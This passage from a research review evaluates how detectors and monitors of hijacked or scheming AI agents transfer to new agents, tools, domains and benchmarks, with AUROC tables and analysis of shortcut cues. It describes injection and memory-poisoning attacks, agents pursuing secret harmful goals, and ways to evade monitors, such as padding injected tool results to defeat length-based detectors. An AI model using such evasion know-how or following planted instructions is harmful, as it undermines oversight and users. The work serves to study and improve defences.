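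Fine-tuning at the highest learning rate pushed the monitor's scores to the extremes. The training labels were always 1 for benign and 10 for scheming, and about 87% of the monitor's scores on the validation data ended up at one of those two values. The monitor could no longer rank the doubtful cases, and the partial AUROC depends on that ranking. The final version used a learning rate 20 times lower. The team tested only two simple fine-tuning recipes on one model, so better methods may still beat the prompt sweep.

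A preliminary experiment from 2025 shows why every transfer score should be reported with an untuned baseline. The developers selected a scheming monitor on four ControlArena environments, where it reached an AUROC of 0.993. It scored 0.939 on agents that had cheated at coding tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The developers' first prompt, written before any selection, had already scored 0.935 on the same test, so the later tuning added only 0.004. Without that baseline, the loss of 0.054 between the two settings would look like good transfer.

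The baseline may have been high partly because the monitors could read the agents' written reasoning when it was available, and because language models had helped to decide which runs counted as cheating. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as those models will look more accurate than it is. The ControlArena test by Storf and colleagues avoids both problems by hiding the reasoning and using a program to check what the agent did.

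### Familiar attacks on a new agent

King and colleagues kept the attack types the same and changed the agent. They recorded a companion set, ACE-XA, in which the agent is Mistral's Devstral 2 running in a small program they wrote, instead of Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code. The set has 592 sessions and covers five of the seven attack families.

For each family, they trained or prompted a detector with ACE sessions from that family only. They then tested it on the new agent's sessions from the same family and on 208 benign sessions from that agent. Three of the detectors read both application records and system calls, while the fine-tuned Llama reads only system calls. The cells are AUROCs.

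| Attack family | Attack set-ups | XGBoost | TabPFN | Qwen3-80B (prompted) | Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 3 | 0.941 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credential theft | 5 | 0.718 | 0.418 | 0.993 | 0.605 |
| Unrequested writing | 1 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.879 |
| Resource exhaustion | 2 | 0.806 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Persistence | 2 | 0.750 | 0.535 | 1.000 | 0.801 |
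| Mean | | 0.842 | 0.662 | 0.998 | 0.849 |

TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, did worse than chance on two families. The earlier tests showed no sign of this. With the same evidence, it had scored 0.874 on new attack families from the old agent, compared with 0.850 for XGBoost.

King and colleagues traced the failure by scrambling one feature at a time and measuring how much the score changed. They attribute it to one feature, the number of distinct file paths beginning with "/tmp", the usual folder for temporary files. Claude Code always writes some files there, so the count was above zero in every ACE session. The new program keeps tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions.

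Benign and attacked sessions in ACE both had files in that folder, so the count is not quite the same kind of shortcut as "ignore previous instructions". But TabPFN had never been given a count of zero, and it apparently treated a difference between two programs as evidence about an attack. XGBoost, which splits each feature at a threshold, did better with the same input. This explanation is plausible, and rerunning TabPFN without the count would test it directly.

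Qwen's near-perfect scores need some caution because the companion set is probably easier than ACE. Qwen averaged 0.998 on it after seeing only two ACE examples for each family, compared with 0.810 on new attack families in ACE with 14 examples. The companion set's 367 successful attacks come from just 13 set-ups, which the team ran many times, and all the results for unrequested writing come from one of them. ACE-XA is good evidence that a change of agent can break a detector, but it can't reliably show how often that will happen.

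The model and the program around it also changed together. The temporary files suggest that the program caused TabPFN's problem, but either change could explain Llama's 0.605 on credential theft. A tester could separate the two by running both models in both programs. Training detectors on the new agent's own sessions would show whether credential theft by Devstral is simply hard to detect.

### Perfect scores from 22 patterns

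Holding out one agent among many gives more comparisons. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) did this with nine open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false rule in the notes an agent keeps between sessions, such as a rule to send reports to a certain outside address. The agent later looks up the rule and follows it.

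The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses 19 features of the tool-call log, all based on which tools the agent called and in what order. The most useful feature is whether the agent looked something up in its memory before sending an email. That feature alone separates successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.956.

Leong held out each of nine models in turn, training the detector on the other eight and testing it on the one held out. The AUROC was 1.000 on six models. On one of the other three, Qwen2.5 14B, the ranking was inverted, so the detector did worse than guessing.

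The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The classifier's features take only 22 distinct combinations of values, and a lookup table of the usual outcome for each combination matches the random forest in cross-validation. When Leong held out the combinations themselves, accuracy fell to that of always predicting the more common outcome. So when one model is held out of training, the other eight can still supply most of its patterns. A score of 1.000 then shows that the ninth model called its tools in familiar ways, but not that the detector could classify a new pattern correctly.

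Another weakness of the test is that its negative examples are failed attacks, not ordinary work. An assistant that looks up a colleague's address and then emails her takes the same steps as a hijacked one. In a separate study of 4,160 benign runs on 13 models, the detector flagged every run with a memory lookup before the email, and between 24.7% and 57.6% of runs overall, depending on the set-up. If one session in a hundred contained an attack, fewer than 4% of the detector's alerts would be correct. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

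Changing the program around the agent can remove the evidence the detector relies on. When GPT-4.1 fetched the poisoned rule with a memory tool, the detector caught all 39 successful attacks. When the program inserted the rule into the prompt automatically, the detector caught none of 57, because the log contained no memory lookup. It also missed all 38 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 when the memory tool was called "memory_search" instead of "recall_fact". It caught most or all of them once Leong set it to treat the two names as equivalent.

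### Agents differ even when nothing is trained

Some of the variation between agents is unrelated to what a monitor has learned. Leong ran the same attack on seven newer models and counted how often a memory lookup came before an email. This check is a fixed rule with no training, yet its alert rate ranged from 40% to 100% across the models.

| Agent model | Runs that trigger the rule | Runs in which the attack succeeds |
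|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always looked up the planted rule but never sent anything to the attacker, so every alert on them was about a failed attack, while nearly every alert on GPT-5.2 was about a successful one. Most rows have only 20 runs, so the exact figures are rough, but the extremes are too far apart to be due to chance.

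A monitor trained on GPT-5.2 and tested on GPT-4.1-mini would therefore lose precision however well it had learned, because a memory lookup means something different in each agent. The tester can distinguish this loss from a training failure by first scoring an untrained monitor, or a fixed rule like this one, on both agents. If the untrained score drops as much as the trained one, the tester has little reason to attribute the drop to the training data.

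### Isolating the person who wrote the attacks

Many companies test their monitors with attacks from a small in-house red team, and a monitor may learn the habits of its members. None of the experiments above can show how much this matters. King and colleagues wrote the changes to ACE's tampered tool servers by hand, but they divided the results by type of attack, not by author. The ControlArena tasks used by Storf and colleagues come from several projects with different designers, but the environments, tools and goals also differ, so any of these differences could cause a drop in score on one of the tasks.

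The contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran would be a good starting point for holding out authors. Its prompts are tagged by team and share one target, so the author can vary while the goal and the setting stay fixed.

A tester might choose 40 teams and take 40 successful attacks from each, so that the most prolific teams don't dominate the data. The tester would first have to remove near-copies, since two teams may have borrowed the same public example. The tester would then run every attack on the same agent, keep the full trajectories, and hold out four teams at a time.

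For each group of four held-out teams, one monitor trains on all 1,440 attacks from the other 36 teams. A second monitor also trains on 1,440 attacks, but 80 of them come from the held-out teams, 20 from each. Both are tested on the remaining 80 attacks by those four teams and on the same benign runs. Only the second monitor has trained on other attacks by the same authors, so the difference between the two scores estimates how much that training helps.

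Forty teams would give a fairly precise answer. If the difference varied between teams with a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% interval for the average would be about ±0.04, provided the teams are roughly independent. A red team of three people could not come close to that precision, however many attacks they wrote.

Some teams will have used a language model to write their prompts. Prompts from two teams that used the same model may be more alike than prompts written by two people, and the test would then partly measure the effect of the generator. The tester should record how each team wrote its prompts and check whether the result holds among teams that wrote by hand.

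Besides writing in an unfamiliar style, new authors may study the monitor and adapt to it if given the chance. To measure the effect of adaptation separately, a tester could recruit new authors and have each of them write half of their attacks without access to the monitor and half while watching its scores. The drop in recall on the first half measures the effect of an unfamiliar author, and any further drop on the second half measures what that author gains from feedback.

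## Experiments that hold out the task, the tools or the domain

An agent can get new tasks or tools while its attackers stay the same. A company might let its email assistant handle refunds, or connect it to a payment system whose tools never appeared in the monitor's training data. Abbasi and colleagues tested several such changes on AgentDrift. New people, companies and tasks made little difference to their detectors, but with new tools, the best of three simple detectors became the worst.

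### Five domains and three detectors

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) contains trajectories from email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Each domain has its own set of 20 to 23 tools, 103 in all. In one banking trajectory, the user wants to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns the fees together with a fake policy that requires an outside address to verify every application. The agent follows the policy and registers that address as a beneficiary.

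The collection contains 5,536 successful attacks, 4,000 ordinary runs, 1,500 harmless runs with suspicious-looking content, and 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted. The AUROC figures below leave out the resisted attacks.

Three of the detectors differ mainly in how they treat tool names:

- The behavioural model uses ten general features, such as the number of calls, the length of the results, and how many tool names contain a word like "send" or "delete". It gives each feature a weight and adds them up.
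- The combined model uses the same ten features and also counts the calls to each individual tool.
- The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the tools in the order the agent called them, along with the ten features.

### New people and new tasks

The earlier finding that new settings (the invented users, companies and contacts) caused no measurable drop in AUROC is surprising, because an AgentDrift setting often reveals the trajectory's class. Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated the categories of trajectory in parallel, and in four of the five domains most settings appear in only one category. A lookup table based only on the setting classifies 86.1% of the test trajectories correctly, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common class.

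The three detectors above can't use this leak because they never read names or addresses. A detector that reads the text could, but AgentDrift also contains plenty of other template wording it could rely on. The small drop in performance on new settings therefore doesn't show that the leak is harmless, since a different detector might depend on it heavily.

The monitors also lost little performance on new tasks. On 35 tasks absent from training, the combined model's AUROC was 0.023 higher than on the ordinary split and the sequence model's was 0.020 lower, both within the margin of error. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a larger network on the same task split. It reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.983 on unseen tasks. They don't report its score on familiar tasks, so the gap is unknown. But a simple baseline they trained on both splits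 scored 0.647 when test tasks also appeared in training and 0.678 when they did not.

### A new domain with new tools

Abbasi and colleagues next trained detectors on four domains and tested them on the fifth. Each cell below gives a detector's AUROC on a domain, first with that domain in the training data and then without it.

| Domain | Behavioural | Combined | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.793 → 0.808 | 0.786 → 0.745 | 0.916 → 0.639 |
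| Banking | 0.832 → 0.854 | 0.853 → 0.828 | 0.915 → 0.736 |
| Web | 0.886 → 0.896 | 0.927 → 0.862 | 0.925 → 0.726 |
| Email | 0.804 → 0.792 | 0.894 → 0.739 | 0.966 → 0.671 |
| Coding | 0.845 → 0.852 | 0.894 → 0.814 | 0.944 → 0.695 |
| Mean | 0.832 → 0.840 | 0.871 → 0.798 | 0.933 → 0.693 |

A developer who looked only at the first number in each cell would deploy the sequence model, which is the worst of the three in every new domain.

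The differences are close to true generalisation gaps, since the training sets are about the same size and both scores come from the same domain, though from different numbers of runs. These detectors were trained from scratch, so an AUROC of 0.5 is a natural baseline for calculating how much of the training gain each one kept. Using average scores, the sequence model kept (0.693 − 0.5) / (0.933 − 0.5), or about 45%. The combined model kept about 80%, and the behavioural model kept all of it.

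The banking results need some caution because that domain has only 256 attacks in which the agent serves the attacker to the end, compared with 720 in each of the other domains. The language model that wrote the attacks kept writing ones that required forwarding emails, which the banking agent has no tool to do, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain's automatic checks rejected most of them.

### Removing tool names gradually

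A held-out AgentDrift domain brings new tools and new kinds of work together. To isolate the tools, Abbasi and colleagues went back to the ordinary split and hid a random selection of tool names at test time. They measured the result by tool coverage, the share of test tool calls whose tool appeared in training:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{test calls to tools seen in training}}{\text{all test calls}}$$

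Coverage is the share of an agent's tool calls that go to tools seen in the benign training runs. If an agent makes ten calls and three go to a new payment tool, coverage is 70%. Coverage is 100% in the test on new tasks, because all tasks in a domain share the same tools, and 0% in the test on new domains.

| Tool coverage | Behavioural | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 78% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
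| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 23% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

The sequence model falls from 0.936 at full coverage to 0.674 at zero, dropping below the combined model somewhere between 78% and 48%. The combined model loses its lead at roughly 50% coverage. With no known tools left, the three detectors rank in the reverse of their order at full coverage.

At zero coverage, the combined and sequence models score about as badly as their average in the new domains, even though the work is familiar. So most of the loss in the new domains probably comes from the tool names.

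Few companies will replace all of an agent's tools at once. Adding one new tool to twenty familiar ones leaves coverage high unless the agent uses the new tool constantly, and at 78% coverage the combined model's score had fallen by only 0.026. The combined model may also fall below the behavioural one less often outside AgentDrift. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one group of tasks at a time in AgentDojo, this did not happen consistently.

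### Why an unknown tool misleads the detector

The sequence model represents every tool as a list of 32 numbers, which training adjusts until they help to separate attacks from benign runs. One extra list stands for any unknown tool. The trouble develops in four steps:

1. Every tool in the training data is known, so the list for unknown tools never comes up.
2. Training never learns useful values for it. A routine penalty on large numbers only shrinks it towards zero.
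3. In a new domain, every call gets this same list. The model can no longer tell a lookup from a payment, and all that remains of the tool sequence is its length.
4. The rest of the network treats the list as meaningful and produces a score that nothing in training has corrected.

In the new domains, the tool part of the network raised the average score of harmless runs by 6.5 on the log-odds scale, compared with harmless training runs. This increase multiplies the odds the model assigns to an attack by nearly 700.

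The combined model has a simpler version of the problem. All its tool counts are zero in a new domain, so its score becomes

$$\text{score} = w_B \cdot z_B + (w_A \cdot c + b)$$

where $z_B$ holds the ten behavioural features, $w_B$ and $w_A$ are the weights on behaviour and on tools, $c$ is the fixed value that zero counts turn into after rescaling, and $b$ is a constant. The part in brackets is the same for every run, so it can't affect which run ranks higher. Only the behavioural part can.

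The combined model's behavioural weights still differ from those of the behavioural model, because training fitted them alongside the tool counts. If the count of calls to a forwarding tool explains many attacks, for instance, training may put less weight on the general feature for sending things. Once the counts disappear, the remaining weights do worse than weights fitted without the counts.

### Hiding tool names during training

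To help the detector work without tool names, Abbasi and colleagues retrained the sequence model, replacing each tool name with the unknown token 20% of the time. This is a form of dropout, a common technique that randomly removes inputs during training so that a model doesn't depend too much on any of them.

The retrained model scored 0.794 with every tool name hidden at test time, up from 0.674. In the new domains, its scores rose from 0.639–0.736 to 0.747–0.870. Retraining did not reduce performance on familiar tools, where the AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.936 before.

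The combined model was retrained with a second copy of the training data added, in which all tool counts were set to zero. In the new domains, the retrained model ranked runs almost exactly as the behavioural model did.

Dropout trains a detector to work without tool names but gives it no information about the new tools. Even with dropout, the sequence model scored 0.006 to 0.061 below the behavioural model in all five new domains.

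A detector can also read a tool's name as text, so an unfamiliar name like "cancel_appointment" still carries some meaning. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet, which converts the text of each step into numbers with a pretrained language encoder, and their version scored 0.904 to 0.959 in the new domains. AlignmentCheck running on Llama 3.3 70B, which had no training on AgentDrift, scored 0.829 to 0.925. AlignmentCheck also uses the meaning of the names, since hiding them all lowered its AUROC on the ordinary split from 0.856 to 0.765.

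The rebuilt DriftNet's success may depend less on what it learned about tools than it seems, because its input also includes the injected text, which one language model wrote for all five domains. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that 28.9% of the injected tool results contain an address at ext-audit.com, an invented internet domain. Even a classifier that uses only words and word pairs scored at least 0.980 in every new domain. To test whether the rebuilt DriftNet generalizes to new tools, an evaluator would also have to use a different language model to write the test injections, or at least hide the repeated addresses and phrases.

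### Why the behavioural model held steady

The behavioural model's steady scores depend largely on two length features, so they may not show that hijacked agents behave alike in every domain. The model's most heavily weighted feature is the average length of the tool results, with shorter results pointing to an attack. Without the two length features, the model lost 0.112 to 0.221 AUROC in every new domain. With only those two features, it came within 0.053 of its full score.

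Short results have no obvious connection with hijacking. In AgentDrift, even the steps before the attack are short in attacked runs, so the cue probably comes from how the language model wrote those trajectories. This shortcut still works when the domain changes because the same model wrote the trajectories for all five domains.

An attacker can exploit it, since the attacker writes part of the tool result. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected result in the ordinary test. With the threshold unchanged, the combined model's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, the sequence model's from 68.2% to zero, and the rebuilt DriftNet's from 79.6% to 53.1%. They didn't run the longer injections on a live agent, so some might no longer work, but padding an email with harmless text is easy.

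### When the threshold fails

A detector's threshold can fail even when its ranking is good. The thresholds here are set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data.

As Abbasi and colleagues hid more tool names, the combined model's false-positive rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657 at an unchanged threshold. The bracketed part of the formula above caused this increase. It can't change the ranking, but it raises every score, multiplying the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. The model then catches more attacks simply because it flags more sessions, whether harmless or malicious.

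In the same test, the sequence model's false-positive rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737. Training with dropout kept it between 0.053 and 0.070, so dropout worked much better for the threshold than for the ranking.

New domains caused similar failures. The combined model's false-positive rate was between 0.121 and 0.321 when training included the domain and between 0.503 and 0.722 when it didn't. Abbasi and colleagues also trained the sequence model three times with different random seeds. The threshold failed in every new domain each time, but whether it was too low or too high varied between runs, so a developer who trained the model once could not have predicted which problem to expect.

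Untrained inputs are not the only cause. The rebuilt DriftNet has none, and it ranked runs well in every new domain, but its threshold still failed:

| New domain | AUROC | What happened at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.959 | False-positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.046 |
| Coding | 0.938 | False-positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.049 |
| Web | 0.904 | False-positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.106 |
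| Banking | 0.917 | Recall fell to 34.5% |
| Email | 0.950 | Recall fell to 62.0% |

The starting rate of 0.001 is for all domains together. In banking, the attacks still mostly scored above the benign runs, but about two-thirds of the attacks were below the threshold.

The obvious remedy is to set a new threshold on data from the new domain, but labelled attacks are unlikely to be available there. Abbasi and colleagues instead used 200 unlabelled runs to choose a threshold that restored the old alert rate. This lowered the combined model's average false-positive rate to between 0.217 and 0.312. A new threshold can't change how a model ranks runs, however, and when attacks made up only 2% of sessions, the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

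### Why new tasks mattered in another dataset

Zavrak found a much larger effect from holding out tasks. The detector, which Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield, scored 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 on new tasks when it used only each call's tool name, response length, and a hash of the arguments (a number computed from their exact text). The 0.640 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop is probably not due to chance.

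Zavrak's explanation is that different tasks use different tools, so the detector can recognise a task and apply what it learned about it. The dataset has 80 tasks and 34 tools. Recognising the task helps only if attacks are more common in some tasks than in others, or if the detector has memorised what a normal run of the task looks like. The hash would make memorising easy. If harmless runs of a task usually send the same arguments, the detector can learn their hash and treat any other hash as a sign of tampering. On a new task, it has no learned hash to compare against.

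AgentDrift gives detectors much less to memorise. All tasks in a domain use the same set of tools, and 248 of the 250 tasks appear in all four categories, from ordinary runs to successful attacks, so recognising the task is little help in detecting an attack. The detectors also get no hash of the arguments. A model that used only tool counts scored 0.777 on AgentDrift's ordinary split and 0.788 on new tasks.

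Part of Zavrak's drop may come from held-out tasks that used tools missing from training, rather than from memorised tasks. Those tools would create the same untrained inputs as in AgentDrift. Zavrak doesn't report tool coverage, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Detectors that read the text of the arguments and responses lost less, going from 0.992 to 0.891.

### Procedural errors in a new domain

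*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) held out a domain to test a monitor that is a language model rather than a small classifier. The monitor looks for procedural errors, such as a wrong tool call, a pointless loop, or carrying on after the task is finished. These errors don't involve an attacker, so the results are only indirect evidence about attack monitors.

One study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on runs from mathematics, reasoning, coding and web browsing. It then tested the model on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment. Unusually, the study reports all three scores needed to calculate the share of the training gain that was kept.

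| Measure | Untrained | Domain held out | Domain included | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an error (macro-F1) | 70.89% | 83.09% | 83.84% | 0.75 points | 94% |
| Finding the faulty step | 11.48% | 38.25% | 52.54% | 14.29 points | 65% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs. To get credit for finding the faulty step, the monitor had to give the right step number and roughly quote what went wrong there.

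Detection carried over almost completely, but finding the exact step depended more on training on the domain. The 0.75-point gap is too small to interpret, because modest changes in the training data can easily have a larger effect. In another experiment, training on 50,000 examples instead of 60,000 raised the overall macro-F1 by 3.5 points.

The errors in all five domains come from the same process. Liu and colleagues took correct runs, planted an error in each, and had a language model write the remaining steps. They left the normal runs unchanged. A monitor could therefore learn to detect the point where the writing changes, and that cue would work equally well in a new domain. They could remove the cue by having the same model rewrite the later steps of the normal runs without planting an error. The test also covers only one held-out domain.

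### Fine-tuned monitors in new environments

Two studies by AI laboratories and their collaborators tested fine-tuned monitors on agents with a secret harmful goal. In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 70 transcripts from seven task pairs, each combining an ordinary task with a hidden harmful one. On other task pairs, the fine-tuned monitor did noticeably better than the original GPT-4o and came close to or beat more capable models. The same training did not improve the smaller GPT-4o mini, which Kutasov and colleagues suspect wasn't capable enough to learn from such complex transcripts.

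This is encouraging because the monitor improved on tasks outside its training data, although the generalisation gap is unknown.

The OpenAI study *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) mainly tested a different defence, which was to train agents to call a reporting tool whenever they secretly misbehaved. For comparison, it also trained monitors on the same data, which came from 45 synthetic environments and included about 400 pairs of trajectories for each agent model. The test used 15 other environments, where the agents typically made about twice as many tool calls.

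The trained monitors did worse than self-reporting in the new environments. But a self-reporting agent may know what it is trying to do, while a monitor has to infer this from the agent's actions. The monitors' lower performance could reflect that disadvantage, poor generalisation, or both. Lee and colleagues ran the monitors with and without this training, but separating the two causes would also require monitors trained on the test environments.

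Each monitor was also trained on data from the same agent model it was tested on, so the experiment held out the environment but not the agent's typical behavior.

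## Experiments that train on one benchmark and test on another

When a developer trains a monitor on a public benchmark and then runs it on a company's own agents, the tasks, tools, attackers and agent all change at once. Training on one benchmark and testing on another roughly simulates this. Abbasi and colleagues ran such a test with AgentDrift and AgentDojo, and none of their trained detectors did better than guessing on the second benchmark.

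### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on 10,656 AgentDrift trajectories. Only two read the text of a trajectory. They are the rebuilt DriftNet and a word-frequency classifier, which gives each word or word pair a weight and adds the weights up. The other three are the behavioural, combined and sequence models from the tests on new tools. The researchers tested all five on 2,294 AgentDojo runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 runs without an attack. The table cells are AUROCs.

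| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every 95% interval in the middle column includes 0.5. At the threshold set on AgentDrift, the combined model flags 22.4% of AgentDojo's benign runs and 22.5% of its hijacked runs.

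For the last column, the team trained the same designs on about 2,150 AgentDojo runs and tested them on runs with other user tasks. The generalisation gaps range from 0.26 to 0.48. If we take 0.5 as the score without training, the detectors kept essentially none of what they gained from training.

The scores in the last column are slightly inflated, because the attacker's goals in the test runs also appear in training. When Abbasi and colleagues held out the goals instead of the user tasks, the three simple detectors scored only 0.645 to 0.719, while run length alone, with no training, gives 0.675. Those three had therefore learned little about hijackings even within AgentDojo, so their gaps are weaker evidence about transfer than they appear in the table. The word-frequency classifier still scored 0.987 on new goals, so a failure to learn AgentDojo's hijackings is much less likely to explain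 its fall to 0.520.

The mix of agents in the hijacked runs did not cause the failure. GPT-4o produced 81.3% of those runs, but reweighting them to match the mix of agents in the benign runs raised the combined model's score only from 0.473 to 0.486.

### Four changes at once

The two benchmarks differ in at least four ways:

- **Tools.** Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and 69.8% of the test runs use none of the seven. Tool coverage is 7.5%.
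- **Generator.** One language model wrote every AgentDrift trajectory, including the tool results. The AgentDojo runs come from five models calling working tools in a simulated environment.
- **Attack construction.** AgentDrift's generator wrote new injected text for each trajectory, while AgentDojo wraps its attack goals in a few fixed strings.
- **Meaning of the labels.** AgentDrift counts a run as attacked if the agent takes a single step for the attacker, even if it then notices and recovers. AgentDojo normally counts a run only if the attacker's goal was reached.

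AgentDojo differs from the training data in its tools, generator, style of attack and labelling rule, so nobody can assign the drop to one cause. The earlier tests make new tools alone an unlikely explanation. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole AgentDrift domain, none of the test tools were familiar, but the generator, style of attack and labelling rule stayed the same. The rebuilt DriftNet and the behavioural model still ranked those runs fairly well.

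The behavioural model relies heavily on short tool results as a sign of attack, but this cue is reversed in AgentDojo, where hijacked runs have slightly longer tool results than benign ones.

The transfer scores also depend on which runs are used as negatives. AgentDojo has another 4,987 runs in which an attack was present but failed. Adding them as negatives raises the scores to between 0.572 and 0.645, with no change to the detectors. The sequence model's score rises from 0.513 to 0.645, and a developer could honestly report either number. The failed attacks are easy negatives because the detectors trained on AgentDrift rate them as less suspicious than ordinary benign runs.

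A text monitor's performance can depend heavily on which model writes the user's side of the conversation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested monitors on customer-service agents that quietly leave a task unfinished, with no attacker involved. One monitor measured how far the text of a run was from the text of known successful runs. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when an open model replaced GPT-4o as the customer. The AUROC of a monitor that read the agent's internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

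A tester could separate the four causes by changing AgentDrift in stages. The tester would first put AgentDojo's attack strings into its trajectories, then have real agents carry out the tasks, then apply AgentDojo's labelling rule, and finally bring in the new tools. Scoring the same detector after each stage would show which change makes the AUROC collapse.

### What the words gave away

The classifier that uses only word frequencies caught 76.3% of the attacks in AgentDrift with no false alarms. It could do this because each category of trajectory had its own template. Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave the generator separate instructions for each category, including one worked example, and the model repeatedly reused content from the examples. Among the harmless runs with suspicious-looking content, 75.3% mention $5,000 and 77.7% mention a transfer. A quarter of the injected tool results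 contain the words "compliance review ext audit".

A search for exact copies would have missed this, since 99.7% of the injected results are unique.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain had checked for shortcuts. They trained a simple classifier on six hand-picked features, such as the number of outside email recipients and the number of hits from a list of 26 suspicious terms. It had an AUROC of 0.734 and caught 55.4% of the attacks, and they concluded that keyword shortcuts can't solve the benchmark. But the check covered only the shortcuts they had thought of. At least one of the suspicious terms appears in 97.3% of the harmless lookalikes, compared with 71.0% of the attacks. The word-frequency classifier learned its words from the data, including words like "2026" that no designer would list as suspicious.

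They also advised users of AgentDrift to mask names, target addresses and amounts. This is sensible but not enough, because anonymising the names or masking the invented settings made as little difference to the word-frequency classifier as deleting the digits did.

AgentDojo has a cruder version of the problem. A plain search for its five fixed attack strings reaches an AUROC of 0.998, higher than any detector trained on AgentDojo. A classifier that had learned AgentDrift's stock phrases found none of them in AgentDojo and flagged no AgentDojo runs at its AgentDrift threshold.

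### A monitor trained on neither benchmark

AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompt for judging an agent's latest action against the user's request, did much better without training on either benchmark. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that the prompt includes the agent's actions but not the tool results, partly so that text planted in them can't hijack the monitor too.

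In one AgentDojo example, the user asks the agent to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. When the agent opens a third site, AlignmentCheck flags the action because the request doesn't mention that site, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack string.

On the same AgentDojo runs as the trained detectors, AlignmentCheck's 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B is at least 0.41 ahead of every detector trained on AgentDrift. AlignmentCheck is also better at ignoring attacks that failed. It flagged 21.2% of them with Llama and 6.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the word-frequency classifier trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%. (With Llama, most of its alerts would still be false if attacks were rare.)

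Abbasi and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors failed because they were trained on one benchmark, since the task is clearly possible. But Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta may have chosen a prompt that suits AgentDojo, because they tested it on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, all with the same type of attack, and used the benchmark to compare base models.

That could have inflated the 0.930, but it can't explain the whole result. Meta released the prompt more than a year before AgentDrift existed, and AlignmentCheck still scored above 0.8 on AgentDrift with both language models. The prompt's worked examples, on topics such as renewable-energy news and translation into French, also have little to do with AgentDojo's attacks. A prompted monitor therefore works reasonably well on two very different benchmarks, even if 0.930 is too high.

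A bigger problem for the narrow-training explanation is that AlignmentCheck differs from the trained detectors in more than its training. It runs on a far larger model and takes the user's request as input, which none of the five detectors does. Without the request, a detector can't distinguish stealing a budget file from forwarding it as the user wanted.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDrift with AlignmentCheck's inputs, then testing it on AgentDojo, would isolate the effect of training. If the score fell sharply, narrow training would be the cause. If it stayed near 0.93, the small detectors' limited inputs or abilities would be a better explanation. The Kimi model that Storf and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic trajectories did well in real software environments, so a sharp fall isn't certain.

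### Eighteen datasets of prompts

With more than two datasets, a tester can hold out each in turn. Fomin did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Most of the prompts are requests to a chatbot, though some include tool results with planted instructions. Fomin's classifiers read a language model's internal activations.

| Language model | Pooled AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
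|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The pooled scores are nearly identical, and one could not predict from them that the two Qwen classifiers would do so much worse on a new dataset. The losses are smaller than those between AgentDrift and AgentDojo, possibly because the classifiers were trained on about 16 varied datasets instead of one, but Fomin's task is also different.

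The averages combine very different results. With Llama, held-out accuracy was 96.7% on one dataset of prompt injections and 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. For some attacks, the choice of language model matters just as much. On InjecAgent, which plants instructions in tool results, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks and the smaller Qwen classifier caught none.

### When a dataset contains only one class

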